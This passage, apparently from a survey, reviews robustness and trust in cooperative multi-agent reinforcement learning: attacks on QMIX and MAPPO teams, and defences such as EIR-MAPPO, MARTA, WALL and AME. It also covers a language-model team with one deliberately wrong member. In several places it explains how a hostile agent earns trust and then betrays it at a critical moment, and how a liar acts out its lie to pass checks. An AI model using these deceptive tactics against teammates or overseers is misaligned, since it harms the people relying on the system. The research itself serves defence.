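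Honest guesses can still mislead because neighbours may change their guesses after sending them. Suppose both robots at the doors first guess left, and each then switches to the door the other didn't name. Both now guess right, and another round takes them back to left. They can avoid this by learning different roles, with one keeping its guess and the other responding to it.

InfoPG trains agent i with the gradient

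∇J = E[Gᵢ · Σ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ | oᵢ, earlier guesses of agents i and j)], with the sum over i's neighbours j,

where oᵢ is the agent's observation, aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its action after k rounds, and πᵢ combines its encoding and communicative policies. Gᵢ measures how well the action turned out. This is a policy gradient with the neighbours' guesses as extra input.

The basic version of InfoPG never uses a negative Gᵢ because its published algorithm calculates each action's advantage and replaces negative values with zero. The other version, Advantage InfoPG, keeps the negative values, so training also lowers the probability of responses that did worse than expected.

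Basic InfoPG sets negative advantages to zero, while Advantage InfoPG keeps them. This matters when a neighbour is unreliable. Suppose an agent follows its neighbour's guess half the time and ignores it the other half. When it follows, its return is 4 points above average half the time and 6 points below average the other half, so following has an average advantage of −1. Ignoring the guess always has an advantage of 1. Setting the negative advantages to zero raises the average for following to 2, so basic InfoPG makes the agent follow more often even though this lowers its return. Advantage InfoPG uses the original averages of −1 and 1, so the agent learns to ignore its neighbour.

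### What the mutual-information bounds establish

Konan and colleagues explain InfoPG's results by arguing that it increases the mutual information between neighbours' actions. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one agent's action that comes from knowing another's:

I(aᵢ; aⱼ) = H(aᵢ) − H(aᵢ | aⱼ),

where H(aᵢ | aⱼ) is the entropy that remains once aⱼ is known. In a given state, it equals the KL divergence of the joint policy from the product of its marginals, the measure of correlation used earlier. It is one bit for robots that collide every time, half the time at each door, just as it is for robots that split evenly between the two clean exits. High mutual information therefore doesn't mean good coordination.

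The theoretical argument relies on a lower bound:

π(aᵢ* | aⱼ) · log π(aᵢ* | aⱼ) ≤ I(aᵢ; aⱼ),

where aᵢ* is agent i's most likely action given aⱼ. A probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and neither is the left-hand side. Mutual information is never negative. The bound is therefore true for any two agents, including agents that ignore each other completely, and it gives no information about how much their actions depend on one another. Raising the bound during training doesn't force mutual information to rise.

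The proof also ends with an invalid step. If an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, whatever its neighbour does, that step would require −1 to be at least as large as −0.5. The theorem is still true, but only for the simpler reason given above.

Konan and colleagues also assume that an agent would choose uniformly at random if it didn't know its neighbour's action. Under this assumption, more predictable responses mean higher mutual information. For example, if robot 1 is equally likely to choose either door and robot 2 takes the free door with probability 0.9, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It rises to one bit if robot 2 always takes the free door. But InfoPG's training doesn't enforce the assumption. Robot 2 may learn to go right regardless of what robot 1 does, which makes it perfectly predictable but reduces the mutual information to zero.

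They give an upper bound as well, to explain how Advantage InfoPG can weaken a harmful connection:

I(aᵢ; aⱼ) ≤ 2 log |A| + 2 log π(aᵢ* | aⱼ),

where |A| is the number of actions. When robot 2 takes the free door with probability 0.9, this allows up to 1.70 bits, although two agents with two actions each can never share more than one. The bound is tighter than that obvious limit only if the most likely action has a probability below about 0.71. Reducing an agent's confidence from 0.95 to 0.8 therefore lowers the bound without ruling out anything.

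The same problem affects the reported measurements. Konan and colleagues estimate InfoPG's mutual information as the average of the two bounds. For a robot that always goes right, the bounds are 0 and 2 bits, so the estimate is 1 bit when the true value is 0. In their graphs, the estimates rise alongside reward, but they could rise just because the agents became more certain about what to do.

InfoPG may still perform well. Its agents can learn to use or ignore messages through trial and error, and Advantage InfoPG gets the sign of each result right. The tests support the method better than the bounds do.

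### The test with a random piston

Konan and colleagues tested the method on Pistonball, in which five pistons in a row move up and down to roll a ball to the left wall. Each piston can exchange guesses with its immediate neighbours. When all the pistons worked, basic InfoPG averaged a reward of 7.47 and Advantage InfoPG 7.33. The best of the other methods, Model of Other Agents (MOA), which also encourages mutual information between neighbours, scored 4.10. PR2, which predicts actions without communicating, scored 1.90. Communication alone doesn't explain InfoPG's lead, because another method that shares information between neighbours scored only 1.06.

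They then made the middle piston move at random throughout training. The learning curves show that Advantage InfoPG did best, followed by basic InfoPG and then MOA. This order fits the example above, in which an agent that ignores bad results may keep following an unreliable neighbour.

In one recorded test run, the ball started above the two trained pistons to the right of the random one. The trained piston next to the random one hardly changed its action probabilities after receiving the random piston's guess, but did change them after receiving a guess from the working piston on its other side. Together, these two pistons launched the ball over the random piston, and the ball reached the left wall after 37 steps. They had learned to avoid both kinds of harm by ignoring the random piston's messages and keeping the ball away from it.

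Ignoring a random agent's messages makes sense only if they don't match its actions. If a piston draws a new random action after each exchange, its messages don't predict its movement, so its neighbours lose nothing by ignoring them. If it instead announced a random action and then carried it out, its messages could help its neighbours adjust. In the two-door game, this second case would be a leader with d = 0.5 and q = 0, which robot 2 should follow every time.

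Konan and colleagues present the experiment as a case of the Byzantine generals problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan although some may be traitors who send false messages. A piston that moves at random is a much weaker test, because it doesn't choose its actions or messages to do damage. A hostile piston could send accurate guesses until its neighbours relied on them, then send a false one when the ball was in a critical position.

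The other pistons also trained with the same faulty piston in the middle throughout, so they could learn to ignore it without learning to recognise a fault. They might still trust a different piston that failed after training, and might keep ignoring the middle one if it were repaired. The experiment shows that agents can learn to work around a random fault that is present throughout training, but not that they can handle an unexpected fault or a dishonest teammate.

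### Attacks on standard teams

Most attack studies train a team normally and introduce the attack only afterwards, so the agents have no chance to adapt. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) is an early example that tested a StarCraft team of five units trained with QMIX. An attacker with access to one unit's policy altered only that unit's observations, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to zero.

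Lin and colleagues also took direct control of one unit. The team won 3.4 per cent of games when the unit acted at random and none when it followed a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. The average reward fell from 20 without interference to 11.1 with the random unit and 9.4 with the hostile one. In this task, even a random malfunction made the team lose almost every game.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared different kinds of attack on QMIX and MAPPO in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives win rates in per cent, each based on 32 games.

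| Team | No attack | Altered observations | One hostile teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed units, QMIX | 96.9 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Five mixed units, MAPPO | 100 | 65.6 | 0 |
| Eleven marines, QMIX | 100 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Eleven marines, MAPPO | 100 | 31.3 | 0 |

MAPPO was more robust than QMIX to altered observations, but neither method was robust to a hostile teammate. Guo and colleagues also found that reversing a tenth of the rewards during training left every team with a win rate of zero.

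The eleven-marine results help show why one bad teammate does so much damage. With one marine hostile, ten working marines faced eleven enemies. Guo and colleagues note that teams trained with ten marines beat eleven enemies almost every time, so the loss of one fighter can't fully explain the defeats. The other ten had learned to fight as part of a team of eleven, and the hostile marine's behaviour also affected their decisions. This looks like a trust gap that harms the team through the state, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of relying on a teammate that no longer helps from the effect of being misled by it.

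Later work shows that an attacker may need little information. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) tested attacks on 22 tasks in foraging, robot warehouses and StarCraft. One attacker could read and alter the agents' observations but had no access to their actions, rewards or policies. A more limited attacker could alter the observations but not read them.

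In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of these attackers did at least as much damage as an attacker that had also seen the agents' actions and learned to imitate their policy. In two of the six StarCraft tasks, the attacker that could read observations did nearly as well as one with full access to the policy. The more limited attacker was less effective there, and in several StarCraft tasks it did little better than random noise. Andam and colleagues point out that delay can also be harmful. In one foraging task, the strongest interference made episodes almost four times as long.

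Small teams with simple tasks are vulnerable too. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents that shared a standard policy had to find their way across an eight-by-eight grid. Small changes to their observations reduced their success rate to 2.5 per cent, and a stronger attack might have reduced it further.

A team that passes one such test may still fail another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids, covering 13 kinds of disturbance. Some resembled the departures in the two-door game, with one agent following a different policy 20 per cent of the time or every agent doing so 10 per cent of the time.

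Teams that performed well in normal conditions also tended to cope with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. A team that could handle noise in every agent's actions might fail when only one agent's observations were wrong. Of the three methods tested, MADDPG coped better with faulty actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with faulty observations. Pistons trained beside a random neighbour therefore may not cope with a dishonest one.

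Li and colleagues also distinguish robustness (how well a team performs during a disturbance) from resilience (how well it recovers afterwards). Some teams had one without the other. For example, a robot team might keep working while one member malfunctions but fail to recover from an unusual position after the fault ends. The two-door game has only one step, so it can't show this difference.

### What tests of product policies leave open

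All these attack studies used product policies, mainly from QMIX or MAPPO, so a bad teammate could affect the others only through the state. The results show that this influence alone can be enough to defeat a team. Correlated teams have the same weakness, since their agents also respond to a shared environment.

The studies don't show whether conditioning on teammates' actions would help or hurt. A false report gives an attacker another way to do harm, but an accurate one can warn the others that a teammate has departed from its plan. The effect could go either way, as it does in the two-door game depending on whether q is above or below d. To find out, researchers would need to vary faults in agents' actions separately from errors in their reports, and compare conditional policies with product policies under the same conditions.

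Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind in which an autoregressive team has a hostile member. In the closest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained MAT and MAPPO on a complete simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, with agents controlling different joints, and then disabled one part of a leg at a time. The table shows the average scores without retraining, and MAT's score after retraining on the damaged robot with a tenth of the usual data.

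| Disabled part | MAPPO, no retraining | MAT, no retraining | MAT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back foot | 2,936 | 2,100 | 5,646 |
| Back shin | 2,406 | 4,005 | 7,176 |
| Back thigh | 3,043 | 5,361 | 7,460 |
| Front foot | 623 | 1,313 | 6,054 |
| Front shin | 1,715 | 2,435 | 4,373 |
| Front thigh | 3,087 | 5,631 | 8,347 |

Without retraining, MAT scored higher than MAPPO in five of the six cases, which shows that an autoregressive policy doesn't necessarily collapse when one agent stops working. But MAT also outscored MAPPO on almost all the tasks without damage, so this result doesn't show that MAT lost less performance to the fault. Before retraining, MAT reached between 22 and 72 per cent of its retrained score, so its original policy was often a poor fit for the damaged robot, though some of the improvement may have come from the extra training alone.

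A disabled joint is also a limited test of trust, because it fails in the same way at every step and doesn't try to mislead the others. In a centrally controlled team such as MAT, a mechanical fault can make the report wrong too. The decoder passes later agents the action it selected for the joint, but the joint may be unable to carry it out. If robot 1 departs from a central command in 10 per cent of games, the command robot 2 sees is a false report of robot 1's action in those same games. The departures and the false reports are the same events, so d equals q, and seeing the command gives robot 2 no warning of the fault.

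## Learning whom to rely on

An agent that can't trust every report could try to learn which teammates are reliable. One way is to keep a belief about each teammate's reliability and update it by Bayes' rule as that teammate's reports turn out right or wrong.

### Earning trust and then abusing it

Suppose robot 2 starts with odds of 9 to 1 that robot 1 is honest. An honest robot's reports are correct 95 per cent of the time, and a faulty robot's are correct 50 per cent of the time. A correct report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and an incorrect one multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

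If robot 1's first report is false, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1, just below even. If it makes ten correct reports first, the odds rise to about 5,500 to 1. Each false report after that divides them by ten, so they stay above even until the fourth.

A hostile robot can exploit this by reporting correctly while little is at stake and lying when a collision would do the most damage. It can also lie in 20 per cent of its reports indefinitely and look more honest over time, because Robot 2 needs only about 3.6 correct reports to make up for a false one. Robot 2 considers only two types of teammate, honest and faulty, and an error rate of 20 per cent fits the honest type better.

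Robot 2 could protect itself by capping the odds at 9 to 1, so that a single false report always brings them below even. But an honest robot would then lose robot 2's trust after each of its occasional mistakes, at least until its next correct report.

### Beliefs about hidden types

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds this kind of belief into training. In a Bayesian game, players have hidden types. Here, each agent is randomly either sound or hostile at the start of an episode and keeps that type until the end. A hostile agent follows a policy that minimises the team's reward.

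Li and colleagues compare two goals for the sound agents:

- Ex ante: maximise Σ p(θ) · min V(s, θ)
- Ex interim: maximise Σ p(θ | H) · min V(s, θ)

Here θ lists every agent's type, H is what the agent has seen and done so far, and V is the team's expected return. The sums run over all possible θ, and the minimum is over hostile policies. An ex ante agent keeps using the probabilities it started with, while an ex interim agent updates them.

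Suppose an agent earns 10 points by working with a sound teammate, loses 20 by working with a hostile one, and earns 4 by working alone. If 90 per cent of teammates are sound, an ex ante agent always works with its teammate and averages 7 points. An agent that has worked out its teammate's type works with sound teammates and works alone otherwise, for an average of 9.4.

Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy as time goes to infinity, because beliefs converge to the true types. It may do worse before the beliefs converge. The result also depends on hostile agents leaving evidence, and an agent that behaves normally until a decisive moment leaves no evidence until it is too late to respond.

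The algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, extends MAPPO. Bayes' rule requires the other agents' policies, which an agent doesn't have after training, so each agent uses a neural network to estimate its teammates' types from its own history. The simulator supplies the true types as training labels. The hostile policies learn faster than the team's, so the team always trains against something close to a worst-case attacker.

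Li and colleagues tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. After training each team, they trained a new hostile policy to control each of its agents in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three tasks and did as well as a version given the true types. With no attacker, it did about as well as MAPPO, so the beliefs did not clearly hurt performance.

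The ex ante version did worse under attack. In one battle, the hostile marine moved forward and two damaged marines fell back as if help had arrived, which left a weaker teammate exposed.

EIR-MAPPO trains for at most one attacker per episode, but a strategic adversary could take over two agents or switch from one to another partway through.

### Training against induced faults

MARTA, the method from Mguni and colleagues, prepares a team for faults that can move between agents. It adds two learners to training, the Switcher and the Adversary. At each step, the Switcher either does nothing or picks one agent to malfunction, and the Adversary chooses that agent's action, which can be random or as harmful as possible.

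The Switcher maximises

−E[Σ γᵗ · (rₜ + c · fₜ)],

where rₜ is the team's reward at step t, fₜ is 1 if the Switcher causes a fault and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of a fault. It therefore learns to cause a fault only where the team would lose more than c. Take the earlier team that loses 1 point for an early collision but 100 for one at its last decision. If c is 2, the Switcher saves its faults for the last decision. If c is close to zero, it can cause faults everywhere, which tends to make the team too cautious. Another version gives the Switcher a fixed budget of faults instead.

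In a traffic simulation, the Switcher caused most of its faults at junctions, entrances and exits. When faults occurred, adding MARTA to QMIX raised final returns by 11 per cent in traffic, 45 per cent in foraging and 115 per cent in a three-marine StarCraft battle. The gain was only 9 per cent with eight marines, probably because one failure matters less in a larger team. Each result comes from only three training runs.

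Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO. The two did about equally well when the same agent was always at risk. MARTA did better in all four environments when any agent could fail at any step, a condition that breaks EIR-MAPPO's assumption that types stay fixed. MARTA's agents learn to be ready for a fault at the points where it would matter most, so they don't have to identify the faulty teammate.

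The main comparisons all include faults, so they don't show whether MARTA lowers the performance of a team without faults. Mguni and colleagues also say that they model malfunctions, not deliberately deceptive teammates. An adversary could behave well for most of an episode and do damage through a plan that doesn't resemble any single induced fault.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a team against an attack that targets the agents who come to help:

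1. A learned model predicts how much an attack would lower the team's estimated value at each upcoming step. The attack is most likely to start where the drop is largest.
2. The attacker picks an agent at random and makes it take the action with the lowest team value.
3. The attacker works out which other agents would change their behaviour most in response, and makes them take harmful actions for the next few steps.

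The defence, WALL, is QMIX trained under this attack. ROMANCE is an earlier defence that trains against a varied group of attackers, each targeting one agent at a time. The table shows percentage win rates averaged over six StarCraft maps.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Varied attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Against random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
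| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL leads in the last column partly because it was trained on that kind of attack. Its results in the middle columns are more impressive, because it beat the other methods even on the attacks those methods had trained for. It also lost no performance when there was no attack.

The attacker could strike only once or twice per episode, for four steps each time, and could take over fewer than half of the agents. An adversary without these limits could do more damage. Training on stronger attacks may not solve this, since on a map with eight marines the team learned less well when the attacker targeted four helpers instead of three.

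### Making agents depend less on one another

A team can also become more robust without training against any attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* proposes MIR3, which reduces the reward in proportion to the mutual information between an agent's history and its actions. The paper proves that this penalty raises a lower bound on performance under attack. InfoPG has the opposite aim of raising mutual information, in its case between neighbours.

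The penalty can also make agents ignore useful information. In the earlier example, following robot 1's reports raises robot 2's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent. If the penalty is more than about 0.13 points per bit, robot 2 maximises its penalised reward by ignoring the reports and always going right. A hostile robot 1 could then do harm only through its movements.

### Judging teammates by what they do

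Other methods give agents an explicit measure of trust. *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) studies agents on a grid that try to agree on a value of 0 or 1, where 1 is correct. At each step, every agent adopts a value chosen at random from its own and its neighbours'. Unreliable agents always send 0. If everyone trusts everyone, a single unreliable agent will eventually spread the wrong value to the whole grid, because the 1s can disappear while that agent keeps sending 0.

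In RLTC, each agent keeps a yes-or-no trust setting for every neighbour and ignores those it distrusts. It learns by trial and error when to change a setting, and earns a reward when it and its neighbours all hold the correct value. In grids of 16 agents, agents using RLTC reached the correct value more often than agents that trusted everyone.

But reliable agents often distrusted one another, so RLTC can waste good information even when no agent is faulty. An agent also chooses its settings without looking at the values its neighbours send during the episode. The unreliable agents kept the same positions throughout each run, as InfoPG's random piston did, so the others didn't have to learn to recognise a fault. An adversary could behave well during training and start sending false values afterwards.

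In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) have agents check messages against behaviour at test time. Each agent reports what it observes. The listener works out what it would do in the reported situation and checks whether the sender's action was about as good. If robot 1 reports that the left door is blocked and then walks through it, robot 2 trusts robot 1 less. The listener must be able to see the sender's actions and must either share the sender's policy or have a copy of it.

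They tested the method on a map-coverage task with three cooperative agents and one self-interested agent that had learned to send misleading messages. The checks worked about as well as a filter trained to spot unusual messages. When the cooperative agents trained further and their messages changed, the checks still worked but the filter no longer worked well. However, agents wrongly distrusted cooperative teammates more often than they trusted the self-interested one, which would hurt a team whose members are all cooperative. A liar can also pass the checks by acting out its lie. For example, robot 1 can falsely claim that the left door is blocked and then go right, as an honest robot would if the door were blocked.

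*Developing Targeted Communication through a Trust Factor in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Di Rienzo, Frattolillo et al., 2024) defines trust as the share of a teammate's actions that an agent predicts correctly. The agent's policy takes the predicted action as an input, which makes it similar to the conditional policies in CoDAIL and ROMMEO. In a foraging task with one reliable and one unreliable teammate, the agent's trust score was much higher for the reliable teammate, and the agent earned much more when it relied on that teammate.

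The score measures how predictable a teammate is, not how helpful. The inspector that always goes right would get a perfect score, although it isn't trying to help anyone get out. That is fine for robot 2, which only needs to know which door will be free. But a teammate that chooses its action by coin toss and truthfully announces the result would score about 0.5 if the agent predicts its actions without hearing the announcement, even though robot 2 could safely rely on the announcement every time. A strategic adversary could earn a high score by acting predictably until a surprise would do the most harm. Di Rienzo and colleagues didn't test the method with two reliable teammates, so we don't know how much it would reduce performance, if at all, when the whole team is reliable.

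### Trust without identities

In some settings, agents can't tell who did what. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, propose Emergent Trust Learning for self-interested agents that see only their own surroundings and rewards. After each step, an agent updates a single number:

new trust = old trust + α · support − β · harm + γ · (long-run trust − old trust).

The result stays between −1 and 1. Support and harm measure how well things went for the agent, such as how much food others left for it. The constants α, β and γ set how strongly it reacts to good outcomes, bad outcomes and its long-run average. High trust makes the agent more cooperative.

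In one test, four agents each occupy a floor of a tower, and a platform carrying four units of food moves down past them. Each agent can take up to two units, and the agents change floors at random after each round. With Emergent Trust Learning, the success rate stayed above 90 per cent, while two standard learning algorithms never cooperated reliably. When Chen and colleagues forced all the agents to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, the success rate took about 3,000 episodes to recover to 90 per cent.

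They also tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, including against partners that cooperated at first and later defected. It had the highest success rate of all the strategies. But a game counted as a success if the agent averaged more than 2.5 points per round, so an agent could be exploited many times and still succeed. An agent gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and none for cooperating with a defector. If a partner cooperates for 400 rounds and then defects for 100, the agent could keep cooperating for 49 of those 100 rounds and the game would still count as a success.

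With a single trust value, one bad agent can also make another agent less cooperative towards everyone. The tests don't measure how much reward a group of sound agents loses when bad luck lowers their trust in each other.

### Outvoting false messages

An agent may not need to know which teammates are sending false messages if enough of the others send true ones. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). During training, each agent acts on a random subset of k messages. After training, it runs its policy on every subset of size k and takes the action it chose most often, or the median if actions are continuous.

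AME assumes that fewer than half of an agent's incoming messages are false, but that isn't always enough for its guarantees to hold. Suppose an agent receives eight messages, two of them false, and k is 2. Of the 28 two-message subsets, 15 contain only true messages and 13 contain at least one false one. AME guarantees the choice only when the winning action gets more than 13 votes, because at least one subset of true messages must then have supported it. For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must contain only true messages, as they do here. With three false messages, only 10 of the 28 would, so k would have to drop to 1.

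The guarantee is weaker for continuous actions because the median only has to lie between actions that true messages support. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car that can safely drive at 45 miles per hour if some true messages support 40 and others support 50. But for the robots at the doors, an action midway between left and right would lead into the wall.

Sun and colleagues tested AME with k = 2 in a food-collecting task with nine agents and an inventory task with ten. With one or two false messages, its rewards stayed close to those without an attack. Ordinary agents sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer applied, but AME still did better than the ordinary agents.

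Each vote uses only part of the available information, which is a disadvantage when all teammates are reliable. A smaller k makes the agent safer but less well informed. Every decision also requires running the policy many times. An adversary that controls half or more of the messages can break the guarantee, and one that controls a teammate's actions can do harm without sending any messages.

### A language-model team with one bad member

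In *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agents are language models that learn whom to communicate with. In each round, an agent can work alone, send its answer to everyone, ask one other agent, collect everyone's answers, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. QMIX trains these choices for accuracy and low cost, and a final model combines the answers.

To test robustness, Jiang and colleagues replaced one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They used only 70 questions, so the table also gives each drop in accuracy as a number of questions.

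| Method | Drop in accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Q-Mix | 2.86 points | 2 |
| LLM-Debate | 8.57 points | 6 |
| GPTSwarm | 10.00 points | 7 |
| AutoGen | 10.00 points | 7 |

Agent Q-Mix did best, but only by four or five questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its agents chose forms of communication that limited the bad agent's influence. The accuracy figures alone can't confirm this, since the final model may also have rejected wrong answers that reached it.

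Learning whom to communicate with didn't seem to have a downside when all the agents were sound. Before the replacement, Agent Q-Mix had the highest accuracy on this test among methods using the same underlying model, and it used far fewer tokens than most of the other multi-agent ones. But an agent that is always wrong is a fairly easy opponent. A strategic one could answer easy questions correctly and give plausible wrong answers only to questions the other agents were unsure about.

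### Defending a correlated team

The table compares what each defence needs and what its designers have proved about how it copes with bad teammates.

| Defence | What it needs | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| EIR-MAPPO | Simulated attackers, at most one per episode | In the long run, at least as good as keeping the initial beliefs |
| MARTA | Simulated faults and a cost or budget for them | Convergence to the best worst-case policy, for tables |
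| WALL | Simulated attacks of limited length | Convergence against a fixed attacker |
| MIR3 | A weight for the penalty | A lower bound on performance under attack |
| RLTC | The correct value during training | Nothing |
| Message checks | Teammates' policies and visible actions | Nothing |
| Prediction scores | Teammates' observations and past actions | Nothing |
| Emergent Trust Learning | The agent's own outcomes | Nothing |
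| AME | A limit on the number of false messages | The chosen action has support from true messages, or lies between actions that do |
| Agent Q-Mix | Correct answers during training | Nothing about bad members |

Nobody seems to have combined any of these defences with an autoregressive policy such as MAT. EIR-MAPPO, MARTA and WALL train product policies. Agent Q-Mix comes closest, because its language models answer in order with access to earlier answers, but its learned choices about communication are separate.

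AME already handles messages, but it works best when several of them contain the same information, and a correlated policy often needs every message. In the permutation game with four agents, the last agent has to know all three earlier choices to find the free action. To tolerate one false message out of three, AME would have to set k to 1. Each vote would then use only one earlier choice, which isn't enough to find the free action. Agents near the start of the order have even less protection, because one or two messages aren't enough to outvote a false one.

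Beliefs may fit better, because an agent can follow reports while it trusts the sender and switch to a fixed plan when it doesn't. Suppose robot 1 keeps to its plan 90 per cent of the time, whether it is honest or faulty. Robot 2 should then follow its reports only if they are more than 90 per cent likely to be correct, which requires the odds that robot 1 is honest to be above 8 to 1. If the odds start at 9 to 1, robot 2 would stop following reports after one false one and start again after four correct ones. But if robot 1 had first made ten correct reports, it could cause three collisions in a row before robot 2 went back to the plan.
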